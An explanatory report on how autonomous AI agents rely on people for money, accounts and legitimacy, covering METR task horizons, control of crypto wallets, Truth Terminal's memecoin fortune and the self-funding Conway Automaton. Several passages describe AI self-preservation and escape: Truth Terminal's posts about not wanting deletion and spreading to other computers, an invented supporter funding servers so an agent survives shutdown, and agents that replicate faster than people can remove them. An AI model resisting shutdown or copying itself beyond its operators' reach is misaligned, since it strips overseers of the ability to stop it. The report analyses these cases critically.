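# Humans who supply resources, access and legitimacy to autonomous AI agents

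## What an AI agent needs from people

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions over time with little or no step-by-step instruction. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. A developer makes it an agent by writing a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as its next input. This repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the agent finishes the job, the money runs out or somebody stops it.

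An AI agent usually depends on its operator, the person or firm that sets it up, pays for it and can switch it off. An operator may be a software company with thousands of agents working on its code, or a hobbyist with a rented server and a credit card. Often a different firm trained the model, and if the agent reaches the model over the internet, that firm can also stop the agent by closing the operator's account.

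Agents can now work for long stretches without instructions, but they still depend on people for money, accounts, permissions, physical work, legal standing and public acceptance. How much more can agents bring about with this help, and can the people who give it take it back? If enough people gave it, could AI systems come to dominate human interests?

Calling these agents "autonomous" tends to hide their dependence on people. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, take autonomy in AI to mean the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. They borrow a scale from 1990 on which a system at the lowest level achieves objectives set for it, one at the middle level adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the top develops its own objectives. The scale describes who directs a system but not who pays for it, and even an agent that chose all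 its own objectives would stop running if its operator stopped paying.

### How long agents work unaided

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while being timed. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

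On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reported that the model had completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes to bracket its ability, and the newest models pass some of the hardest tasks METR has. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

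METR's horizon figure measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR says plainly that it is not the time an agent can be left alone, though people often read it that way. On the tasks they complete, agents typically work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, relays Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat application. That figure does refer to running time, but it is a company's claim about its own product.

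An agent can also run for months on a model with a short horizon, provided its work comes in small pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The resources an agent gains are only loosely related to how hard a problem it can solve. By Lee's figures, the horizon of the leading models grew from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, and during that period people built a cryptocurrency fortune around Truth Terminal, a chatbot account on social media.

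The figures are lower inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate depended heavily on the work; it was 79% for monitoring a model's training and 35% for launching the model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolating from METR's benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. Hong (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, examined ordinary office work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

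Part of the gap comes from the scoring. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a computer, and METR reports that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the result. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's staff, they produced none that the staff thought useful. A fair reading of the May result is that agents can complete tidy technical tasks of about 16 hours half the time, but that figure shouldn't be applied to messier work.

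Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and few involve the careful use of a scarce resource. METR's staff also set up access to the model, give it tools, fix its budget and restart runs that break, which is why a single evaluation takes them one to two weeks or more. The horizon therefore shows what an agent can do once people have supplied everything it needs, but the test was not designed to measure whether the agent could have obtained those things itself.

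### Resources, access and legitimacy

Most of what an agent needs from outside falls under a few headings.

| What the agent needs | Who ordinarily supplies it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for computing | An operator, donor or investor with money to spend | Resources |
| Physical presence | A worker who collects a parcel, plugs in a machine or attends a meeting | Resources |
| Verified accounts | A person who passes an identity check, or who shares a login | Access |
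| Enforceable contracts | A person or company that a court can hold to the bargain | Legitimacy |
| Public acceptance | Customers, followers and officials who treat the agent's dealings as normal | Legitimacy |

Resources are the money, computing power and labour that an agent can use. A follower who sends $100 towards an agent's server bill supplies a resource. Access means the accounts, credentials and permissions that let an agent act on systems it could not otherwise use, as when a user allows an agent to read and send her email. Legitimacy is the social acceptance or legal recognition that makes others treat an agent's actions or holdings as proper. A gallery supplies legitimacy when it lists an agent as the artist and sets aside the sale price as the agent's own.

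There are ways around most of these needs. Any person or program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing a passport. An operator can download some models and run them on a home machine, outside the control of the firm that trained them. An agent might earn its own money or break into someone else's account. These methods more often shift the dependence elsewhere than end it. The home machine still needs a room and electricity, and the holder of cryptocurrency still has to find someone who will accept it in exchange for something useful.

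Legitimacy cannot be stolen the way resources and access can, because it exists only in what other people think and do. An agent that poses as a human consultant may win clients, but they have accepted it as a human and may well withdraw that acceptance when they learn it is an AI.

### Supporters, and what they know

A supporter is anyone who supplies an agent with money, access, labour or legitimacy, regardless of what they know or intend. This deliberately broad definition includes operators, investors, people who run errands for an agent and people an agent has tricked. It excludes someone whose password an agent has guessed, because that person supplied nothing.

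People who help AI agents can be sorted mainly by what they know and why they help. A knowing supporter knows that the recipient is an AI agent and what it is likely to do with the help. Some people help for pay, meaning an agreed sum for a job, and some for profit, meaning they hope to gain if the agent or its token does well. Some help out of curiosity about what will happen. Others help out of attachment to an agent they have grown fond of as a companion or character, or out of conviction that AI systems deserve help or freedom. Still others help out of rivalry, because the agent may give them an advantage over other people.

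Three invented cases show why the act alone settles very little. In each, somebody lends an agent a bank account.

Marta has been messaging a designer abroad who says his bank has frozen his payments. She accepts $800 from his clients into her account and sends it on. Marta is a deceived supporter because she thinks she is doing a friend a favour and doesn't know the designer is an AI agent.

Dev answers an advertisement on a website for odd jobs. The client, identified in the advertisement as an AI agent, offers $50 a week to anyone who will receive payments and forward them. Dev doesn't ask what the money is for. He is a hired supporter who knows that the client is an AI agent but, unlike a knowing supporter, doesn't know the purpose of the payments.

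Ilse is a knowing supporter who acts out of conviction. She has followed one agent's posts for months and has read its published plan to rent servers where it could keep running if its operator shut it down. She thinks it should have that chance, so she opens an account in her own name and gives the agent the login.

The bank's records would look much the same in all three cases, showing a human customer with valid papers and money moving in and out. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need to know what each person had read and been told. The distinction also matters in practice because different things would stop each of them. Marta would presumably stop if someone told her the truth. Dev might stop if he got a better offer or learned that he could be prosecuted. Ilse already has the facts, so only an argument or a legal barrier is likely to stop her.

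The labels can overlap because "deceived" and "knowing" describe what a person knows, while "hired" describes why they help. Dev would be both hired and knowing if the client had shown him Ilse's document. Knowledge also comes in degrees. An agent's operator often can't confidently predict what it will do next month, and it would be unreasonable to expect a stranger who sends it $20 to know more. A supporter counts as knowing if they had a fair idea of the likely use. A person who deliberately avoids finding out is hard to classify under any definition.

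### Nominal and effective control

Whether an operator who can switch an agent off controls it depends on what control means, and writers who warn of a "loss of control" over AI have seldom defined it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that the phrase usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. They start instead from what people want to achieve, and define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

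In this framework, an entity sets goals and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. An AI agent can be part of an operator's system, or the whole of it. If its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, it can also be an entity, and calling it one doesn't require deciding whether it is conscious. Being in control has four conditions. The entity must be able to set and change its goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must also have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, which is called requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. Finally, the parts of the system, including any people who work in it, need goals that fit the entity's own well enough.

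These conditions help distinguish nominal control, the formal right to decide over an asset or system, from effective control, the practical ability to determine what happens to it, though ownership seems to confer both. Suppose a woman runs an agent that trades shares for her. She has full nominal control because the account is hers and she may close it at any time. But the agent makes 4,000 trades a day, and she sees only a weekly summary that the agent itself writes, so she has almost no way to observe what it is doing. Even if she read the raw records, she might get through fifty trades in an evening, far too few to catch a bad one in time. The assistant who could stop the agent while she is away takes a share of the profits, which gives him a reason to let it run.

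Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that a person can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, someone who gives an agent a tenth of her savings to trade may lose control of the trades but still control her retirement.

The split between nominal and effective control is sharper with cryptocurrency, because only whoever holds a wallet's private key, a secret number, can move its funds. An operator may announce that a wallet belongs to his agent but keep the key himself. The agent then owns the money in name only, and the operator decides what happens to it. Conversely, a foundation might own the wallet on paper while the only copy of the key sits on a server that only the agent can read. The agent then has effective control for as long as someone pays for the server.

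If the foundation stops paying, the agent stops, and the server's owner may wipe the disk that holds the key. The foundation would then have ended the agent's control of the money without gaining any itself. This fits Chin and colleagues' general point about AI that people can lose control of something they care about even when no AI system has gained it.

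## Truth Terminal and the cryptocurrency fortunes of 2024

In October 2024, strangers sent cryptocurrency to a wallet in the name of Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. Analysts and news sites began calling the chatbot the first AI millionaire.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes Truth Terminal as the most famous agent of its kind, one that received a wallet and raised the wallet's value to over $1 million through promotion. BeInCrypto, a news site, said that the chatbot ran its account "without human involvement". Both descriptions leave out that Andy Ayrey, who built the chatbot, still chose among its outputs after switching it on and held the wallet's private key.

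### How Ayrey made the chatbot

Ayrey, a researcher and artist, spent part of early 2024 talking with Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. He then set two copies of the model talking to each other and put the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms, according to Mike Solana's *Slop World*, a 2025 issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires that includes a profile of Ayrey by Blake Dodge. Many of the roughly 9,000 conversations drifted towards mysticism. In one, the copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image notorious on the early internet.

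That summer Ayrey tried to train a model to talk like him. He fine-tuned Llama, a freely downloadable model, by training it further on a much smaller set of texts. Agnew puts that set at about 500 megabytes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the research organisation CIP. A mistake in Ayrey's code filled the set with moments when something he had said made Claude refuse. The model wrote crude, funny, attention-seeking posts and kept coming back to goatse.

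Truth Terminal also wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and that it wanted to get onto other computers. These statements are weak evidence that it wanted either thing, because the conversations behind the project were full of AI models discussing their own existence. Ayrey told Agnew that people who treat such systems as persons don't realise they are speaking to "a mirror of sorts".

Most reports say the account on X opened in June 2024, though *Slop World* puts it in July. It had 8,000 followers within a week, and one of the earliest was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z.

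### The Andreessen grant

Andreessen publicly asked the account what its goals were and what money it needed. Its replies mentioned a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". According to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, he agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the transfer to July 9, 2024. *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, from the Argentine news site MDZ, adds that he attached no conditions. These terms gave Andreessen no share in anything the chatbot might later earn, so some later accounts are wrong to call the grant an "investment".

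According to MDZ, when Andreessen asked for a wallet address, the model produced one that didn't exist, and any bitcoin sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet, gave the model's software access to it and corrected the post. The first purchase was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for access to an image generator. MDZ gives no source for this account, and IBM says only that the AI provided an address. If the account is right, the grant arrived only because Ayrey caught the error.

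Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the chatbot's independence for fun. Protos doesn't show what Andreessen believed, but its legal point is sound enough. Ayrey owned the assets and had the duties that came with them, including those on advertising and promoting securities. In the terms used earlier, Andreessen looks like a knowing supporter who acted out of curiosity or amusement. He knew the recipient was a chatbot with a human operator, and he had read what it proposed to do with the money.

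### GOAT

In the autumn, Truth Terminal began posting about a new species of goatse, "Goatseus Maximus", and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin, then created a token of that name with the ticker GOAT. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the posts came first, then the token, then the chatbot's endorsement of it. Ayrey has said that neither he nor the model created GOAT.

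GOAT's price rose about 70,000-fold, from a low of $0.0000195 on October 10, 2024 to a high of $1.36 on November 17, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. Traders rushed to buy similar tokens on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT runs on. Fortune (2024) reported on October 24 that Solana had reached a record of almost 9 million daily users and that they had paid $4.5 million in transaction fees in one day. GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at $1.3 billion. It had fallen to $510 million by December 19, according to a later Fortune report (2024).

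Very little of this money went to Truth Terminal. A person who buys GOAT pays whoever is selling it, and none of the sales came from the chatbot's wallet. Market capitalisation is only the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, about a billion for GOAT. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis firm Arkham, found that the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT on October 15, or 0.2% of the supply. People had sent these tokens as gifts after a user on X prompted the chatbot for a Solana address.

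A speaker in *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), a video from Andreessen's firm a16z, marvelled at a coin with "no underlying value" that had reached $300 million through an AI bot's marketing. The marketing may well have worked, but the gains would have gone mostly to the holders of the other 99.8% of the coin.

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, used daily balances and prices up to February 2026 to reconstruct the gains and losses of 287,946 wallets that had held Truth Terminal's token. About 36% had a gain and 54% had a loss, and the median wallet had lost one cent. Together the wallets had a net gain of $24.1 million, but the top 1% of the profitable wallets made 78% of all the profits. These figures are approximate because the method can't distinguish gifts from purchases.

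### What the wallet was worth

Arkham valued the 1.93 million GOAT at about $635,000, which implies a price of $0.33 each. The same tokens would have been worth very different amounts on other days. The table's values for later dates are based on the assumption that the number of tokens stayed the same, and the last row uses the price on CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | Value of 1.93 million | Source of the price |
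|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| November 17, 2024 | $1.36 | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| December 19, 2024 | $0.51 | $980,000 | Fortune |
| April 2026 | $0.019 | $36,000 | CoinMarketCap |
| August 2026 | $0.014 | $27,000 | CoinGecko |

These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the whole holding by the price of the last small trade. Whether the holder could sell everything at that price depends on how much money is available from buyers.

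Tokens like GOAT trade largely through pools, each holding *x* tokens and an amount *y* of another currency. In the most common design, the pool's software sets prices so that *x* times *y* stays constant. A person who sells *s* tokens into the pool therefore receives *y* × *s* / (*x* + *s*) of the other currency. Each token sold lowers the price of the next, and the whole sale multiplies the price by (*x* / (*x* + *s*))².

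In April 2026 CoinMarketCap put GOAT's liquidity, the money and tokens available in such pools, at 7.64% of its market capitalisation. If one pool held all of it, split evenly between GOAT and the other currency, the pool would contain about 38 million GOAT. Selling 1.93 million GOAT into it would raise about 95% of their paper value and lower the price by about 9%. If the market was similarly liquid in October 2024, the wallet's GOAT could have raised about $600,000, provided nobody else reacted to the sale.

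Other people would probably have reacted to a sale from the wallet. Anyone can watch a wallet on a public blockchain, and many people had bought GOAT because of the story about an AI devoted to it, which a sale would have damaged. Ayrey knew how volatile the market was. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported that a spelling mistake by the chatbot had crashed a token, and quoted his complaint that misunderstandings of how the model worked could move the price "really drastically".

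By late October, Truth Terminal's wallet held over 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because promoters who sent tokens to it could count on people seeing the name. Readers of the Infinite Backrooms transcripts had found a passage describing a memecoin, SCOOP, with half the supply reserved for its creator. Somebody then made SCOOP and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day.

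If SCOOP's pool had been as deep, relative to its size, as GOAT's was in 2026, selling half the supply at once would have taken almost all the money in the pool and raised only about $500,000, or 7% of the $7 million.

By January 2025 Truth Terminal's holdings were worth far more on paper. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, counted more than 500 tokens with a combined value of $43 million, and noted that selling them would more or less destroy the projects behind them. More than $25 million of that came from a single gift of 90,000 BORI, an obscure token priced at nearly $280. MDZ puts the peak at $66 million. GOAT can have accounted for only a small part of either total.

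### The foundation and the holdings in 2026

Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled the wallet and would hand it over to a legal entity. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, the entity would be a trust or something similar, and he would not touch the holdings until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. He also disclosed 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth $490,000. People had given him these too, and he said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the chatbot worked.

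Ayrey set up the foundation in January 2025. According to Coinlive, he said it would hold all of Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property, protect the chatbot from interference and act as a temporary guardian of sorts. His stated long-term aim is for Truth Terminal to answer only to itself. Tax was another reason for the foundation. According to Vasileva, lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to the chatbot without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill on paper gains. A later section discusses how far such a foundation can legally own things on an agent's behalf.

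The first large sale, on January 21, 2025, was of Fartcoin, another memecoin that grew out of the chatbot's output. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed earlier that month how to manage the assets without disrupting the market. They accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who had to promise not to move the price by reselling. By Vasileva's count, the deal covered 15 million tokens. Another trader exchanged Fartcoin at about $1.33 each around that time. At that price, the 15 million tokens would be worth about $20 million, though a buyer who accepts limits on resale normally expects a discount.

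People turned some of the fortune into real money, which took a committee, a private negotiation and a contract with a buyer.

Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT. Shortly after the announcement, according to CoinGape, a large trader swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and many onlookers suspected a connection to Truth Terminal. The amounts support that suspicion, since adding 3.07 million to the original 1.93 million gives 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva says the chatbot held afterwards.

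At the August 2026 price, a holding of that size would be worth about $70,000. Yu and colleagues list only $17,485 of assets for Truth Terminal on November 30, 2025. That total can't include 5 million GOAT, which would be worth $58,000 even at the lowest price CoinGecko has recorded. Either the foundation had sold or moved most of its GOAT by then, or the $17,485 covers only some of its wallets. The second seems more likely, because the original wallet had sent its remaining Fartcoin to a new address in January 2025. Either way, most of the $43 million is probably gone, and GOAT has lost 99% of its peak price.

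The most recent account, from MDZ, was online by June 2026. MDZ names the foundation as Truth Collective, a non-profit that manages the assets, and reports that the X account has 250,000 followers. Programmers were still making memecoins and sending some to the wallet in the hope of a mention. MDZ presents the chatbot as a legal prisoner that earned $66 million and can't spend a cent of it, but the Fartcoin sale shows that the people running the foundation could spend the money.

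### Who controlled the account and the money

The phrase "AI-controlled account" runs together several jobs that different people did.

| Step | Who did it | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the posts | The model | All of the wording, by Ayrey's account |
| Selecting and filtering posts | Ayrey | None |
| Creating GOAT | An anonymous user of pump.fun | The name and the idea |
| Holding the keys | Ayrey, then the foundation from January 2025 | None for the Solana wallet; possibly some access to the bitcoin wallet |
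| Giving money and tokens | Andreessen, GOAT traders and promoters of other memecoins | Posts about what it needed |
| Buying GOAT on the market | Traders | Endorsements |
| Publicising GOAT | The model, traders, news sites and a16z | Frequent posts |
| Selling Fartcoin | Ayrey and the finance committee | None reported |

The model had more influence over its posts than over anything else, but Ayrey still screened them. The Defiant quotes him as saying that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not put messaging into its prompts. He told Agnew that he selects branches of the model's output, finds the parts that stand out and has the model continue from there. Blockworks reported that he approved each post. These statements are compatible because Ayrey could choose the text without writing it.

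Someone who only chooses among a model's outputs can still strongly influence what gets posted. If a model generates five continuations at each of six points, there are 15,625 possible posts, and the person choosing decides which one appears. The model writes every word, but a different chooser could have produced a very different character from the same model. The writer at Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the account towards Andreessen, but nobody outside the project can check that.

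But Ayrey had limited control over the account. The model's personality came from a coding mistake. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* describes his surprise when the experiment turned to cryptocurrency, a field he said he knew little about. Once promoters found the account, they flooded it with messages, and it once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey later added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency, and *Slop World* quotes him on things he doesn't let it post. Someone also hacked Ayrey and used the access to cheat token buyers.

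Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, Ayrey had firm control over whether a given post appeared, but much less over what strangers would do with it. The control he lacked went to traders, promoters and, for a while, a thief, rather than to the model.

According to MDZ, Ayrey created the Solana wallet and the model never had access to it. Blockworks wrote in October 2024 that Truth Terminal couldn't yet sign transactions. Ayrey had effective control because he had the key, and nominal control because there was no other legal owner. In January 2025 nominal control passed to the foundation, and effective control to whichever of its people hold the keys. Truth Terminal was called an "AI millionaire" because of this wallet, though it neither owned nor controlled it. The bitcoin wallet comes closest to an exception, if MDZ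 is right that the software had access to it, but Ayrey had granted that access and could revoke it.

*Slop World* reports that in later conversations the model repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money. The model had no means of transferring the money, so Ayrey would have had to carry out the gift himself, which shows how little the name on the wallet meant.

Some of Ayrey's statements are more credible than others. His admission that he held the wallet is the most believable, because it undercut the story of an independent AI that traders preferred and exposed him to tax and legal claims. Others could check his claim that he did not trade his own GOAT against public records. His claim that he did not slip messages into the prompts rests on his word, and he had a financial interest in being believed, because his tokens were worth more while people thought the chatbot was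 speaking for itself.

### Whether the model persuaded him

Ayrey also told Agnew that the model had "persuaded me", through its humour and stickiness, "to take actions on its behalf". If so, who held the key matters less than it seems, because an agent that can't move money could still have a large effect if the person who can move it does what the agent's output suggests.

Truth Terminal's output seems to have influenced Ayrey. He spent months on the project, opened wallets, dealt with lawyers, recruited a committee and founded an organisation whose declared purpose is to help a chatbot reach its goals. He probably would not have done all this for a model that produced dull text. He has also described an existential crisis brought on by some of what the model wrote to him. An output can change what a person does without any intention behind it, much as a novel can.

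Ayrey trained the model on his own conversations and chose which of its outputs to develop. The text that moved him was text he had already picked out as the most striking, so he contributed a lot to his own persuasion. He also had other reasons to act: a long-standing interest in how ideas spread, an audience that grew to a quarter of a million, and nearly half a million dollars in tokens. *Slop World* describes him as "at least committed to the bit" of treating the chatbot as sovereign, which leaves open how literally he means it.

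Protos points out that Ayrey could end the whole project whenever he liked. It is fair to conclude that the model's output influenced him, perhaps strongly, but that he knew he could stop. In the terms used for supporters, he was a knowing operator, and curiosity, attachment and profit all gave him reasons to continue.

The promoters who filled the wallet wanted publicity for their own tokens, and the traders who bought GOAT mostly wanted to sell it for more. Some of those traders were also misled about what they were buying, though not by the chatbot. Protos reports that a false story circulated that the AI itself had launched the coin.

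### Other agents with tokens

Truth Terminal soon had imitators. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) presents Zerebro, an agent that generated its posts from the same Infinite Backrooms material. The paper cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that stories written by an AI can have economic effects. Zerebro's makers set out to use this effect, which traders had discovered by accident with Truth Terminal.

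The largest of the new projects was ai16z, named as a joke on Andreessen's firm. It began in October 2024 as a DAO, a group that manages a shared fund through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain, and used an AI agent to trade the fund's money. Its organisers raised that money by issuing a token intended from the start to finance the agent, whereas Truth Terminal had received a small share of GOAT, which an outsider created. Yu and colleagues put the ai16z token's peak market capitalisation at $2.7 billion, on January 9, 2025. The fund itself peaked at $23 million, less than 1% of that, and had fallen to about $139,000 by the end of November 2025.

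An ai16z agent could also trade without anyone approving each transaction, which Truth Terminal could not do. Developers using ElizaOS, the software behind the agent, can enable this with an optional plugin that adds token swaps to the model's tools. Yu and colleagues could see the fund's trades on the blockchain but couldn't tell whether the software had started them or a person had signed them by hand. When interviewed, the ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

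Virtuals Protocol, which opened its token launches in the same month, turned the idea into a service. It lets developers create an agent, gives the agent an identity that also serves as a wallet, and sells the public a token tied to the agent. Developers had launched over 17,000 agents there by September 2025. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most were basic connections to existing software and few could carry out advanced tasks on their own. Vader AI, one of the better-known agents, had a token worth $143 million at its peak, but its treasury never held more than about $27,000.

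Two employees of Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, and one of Ava Labs, a blockchain company, wrote *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. Their jobs may have influenced their mild conclusion that the market is immature, but the results they report are unflattering to their own industry. Across the 11 projects whose holders they studied, tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their highest prices, and the median holder had not made money in any of them.

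## Agents meant to pay for themselves, and the people who fund them

Truth Terminal and its imitators depended on gifts and token speculation. Other developers wanted agents to be financially self-sufficient, meaning that their earnings would cover their computing and hosting without gifts. Truth Terminal never met this standard, however large its wallet. An agent that costs $12 a day to run and earns $15 a day fixing websites would meet it even with almost no savings. Earnings here means money that people pay for work or in trade, so it excludes stolen funds, which a later section covers.

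Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent to pay for itself as *E*(*R*) ≥ *C*. *E*(*R*) is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. *C* is its cost over the same period, which covers running the model, paying for outside tools, renting a server, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can turn a profit into a loss. If a job pays $5 and each attempt costs $2, an agent that always succeeds makes $3 per job, but one that succeeds one time in four spends $8 for every $5 it earns.

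An agent that covers its costs can still be easy to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that the company whose machine it runs on can shut that machine down, whatever the agent's balance. They reserve the word "self-sovereign" for an agent that can also copy itself to new servers faster than people remove the copies, and can revise its own methods when conditions change.

### Wallets and automatic payment

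An agent's wallet need not involve cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that handle money, applies the term to cryptocurrency wallets, accounts in which a company holds the money, and payment credentials that an owner delegates to an agent.

Cryptocurrency appeals to developers because a program can set up and use a wallet by itself. The program generates a random private key, computes the wallet's address from it and uses the key to sign each payment. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature.

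An operator can keep the key and approve every payment, as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal. A company can also hold the key and sign whatever the agent's software requests, within rules the operator has set. Or the key can sit in a file on the agent's server, which lets the agent pay without anyone's approval, but whoever runs the server can then usually copy the file and move the money too.

Funds can also sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds its own balance. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, nobody, including the creator, can alter such a program once it is running. If the creator limited payouts to $20 a day, for example, neither the creator nor the agent could lift the limit later unless the original code allowed it.

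Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offers agent wallets whose owners can limit spending per session and per transaction. These limits matter more on a blockchain than at a bank because no one can reverse a blockchain payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the academic consortium IC3, recommends combining caps with "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. If an agent has a cap of $20 a day and its owner checks on it once a week, it can lose at most $140 in a malfunction before the owner notices.

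Coinbase also developed x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of requesting it, without anyone opening an account or typing in a card number. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved decades ago but websites rarely used. Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. Its software requests the forecast, and the seller's server replies with code 402, the price and an address for payment. The agent's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and sends the forecast.

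Allen and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make these decisions quickly under a policy its user sets once.

Most x402 payments use stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar, which gives a few companies power over the agent's money. Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions require it. Circle could stop the agent from spending the $500 of stablecoins in its wallet by freezing them, even though, as Qu and colleagues stress, nobody can disable the wallet itself at the level of the protocol.

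### Conway and the Automaton

On February 17, 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The main parts of his project, Conway, were Automaton, a free program for running an agent, and Conway Cloud, which rented out servers and access to language models for stablecoins, with no identity check. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* quotes Wen as arguing that AI is now limited by permission rather than intelligence, because the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human.

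*Automaton*, Conway Research's documentation for the project, describes how the program was meant to work. When a person first starts it, the program creates a wallet, obtains access to Conway Cloud and asks for a name, the creator's address and an opening instruction. It then runs in a loop, and on each turn the model receives its balance and history, chooses an action and gets the result. If the balance runs low, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops if the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself there.

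The program also gives each agent three rules. The first forbids it to harm or defraud anyone, even if it will otherwise run out of money. The agent can edit most of its own code but not the file containing these rules. This protects the text of the rules but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

None of the components was new. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that x402 and agent wallets already existed, and that the popular agent program OpenClaw had made it common for agents to wake themselves at set intervals. Wen combined these in a system that required the agent to earn enough to keep running. Christopher adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at meaningful scale.

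A person has to install the program, write its first instruction and supply its first money, although the documentation claims "No human operator required". The creator can also top up the agent's credit with the program's "fund" command.

Wen didn't show that any agent had covered its costs. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview he gave on February 19, reports that thousands of agents were running and used up server credits within minutes. Wen was loading the credits himself, $1,000 at a time, and had maxed out his personal credit cards, which suggests he was subsidising the agents. He was vague about which ones were profitable, arguing that a successful agent wouldn't advertise its methods. But he could have published one agent's income and costs without revealing how it made the money.

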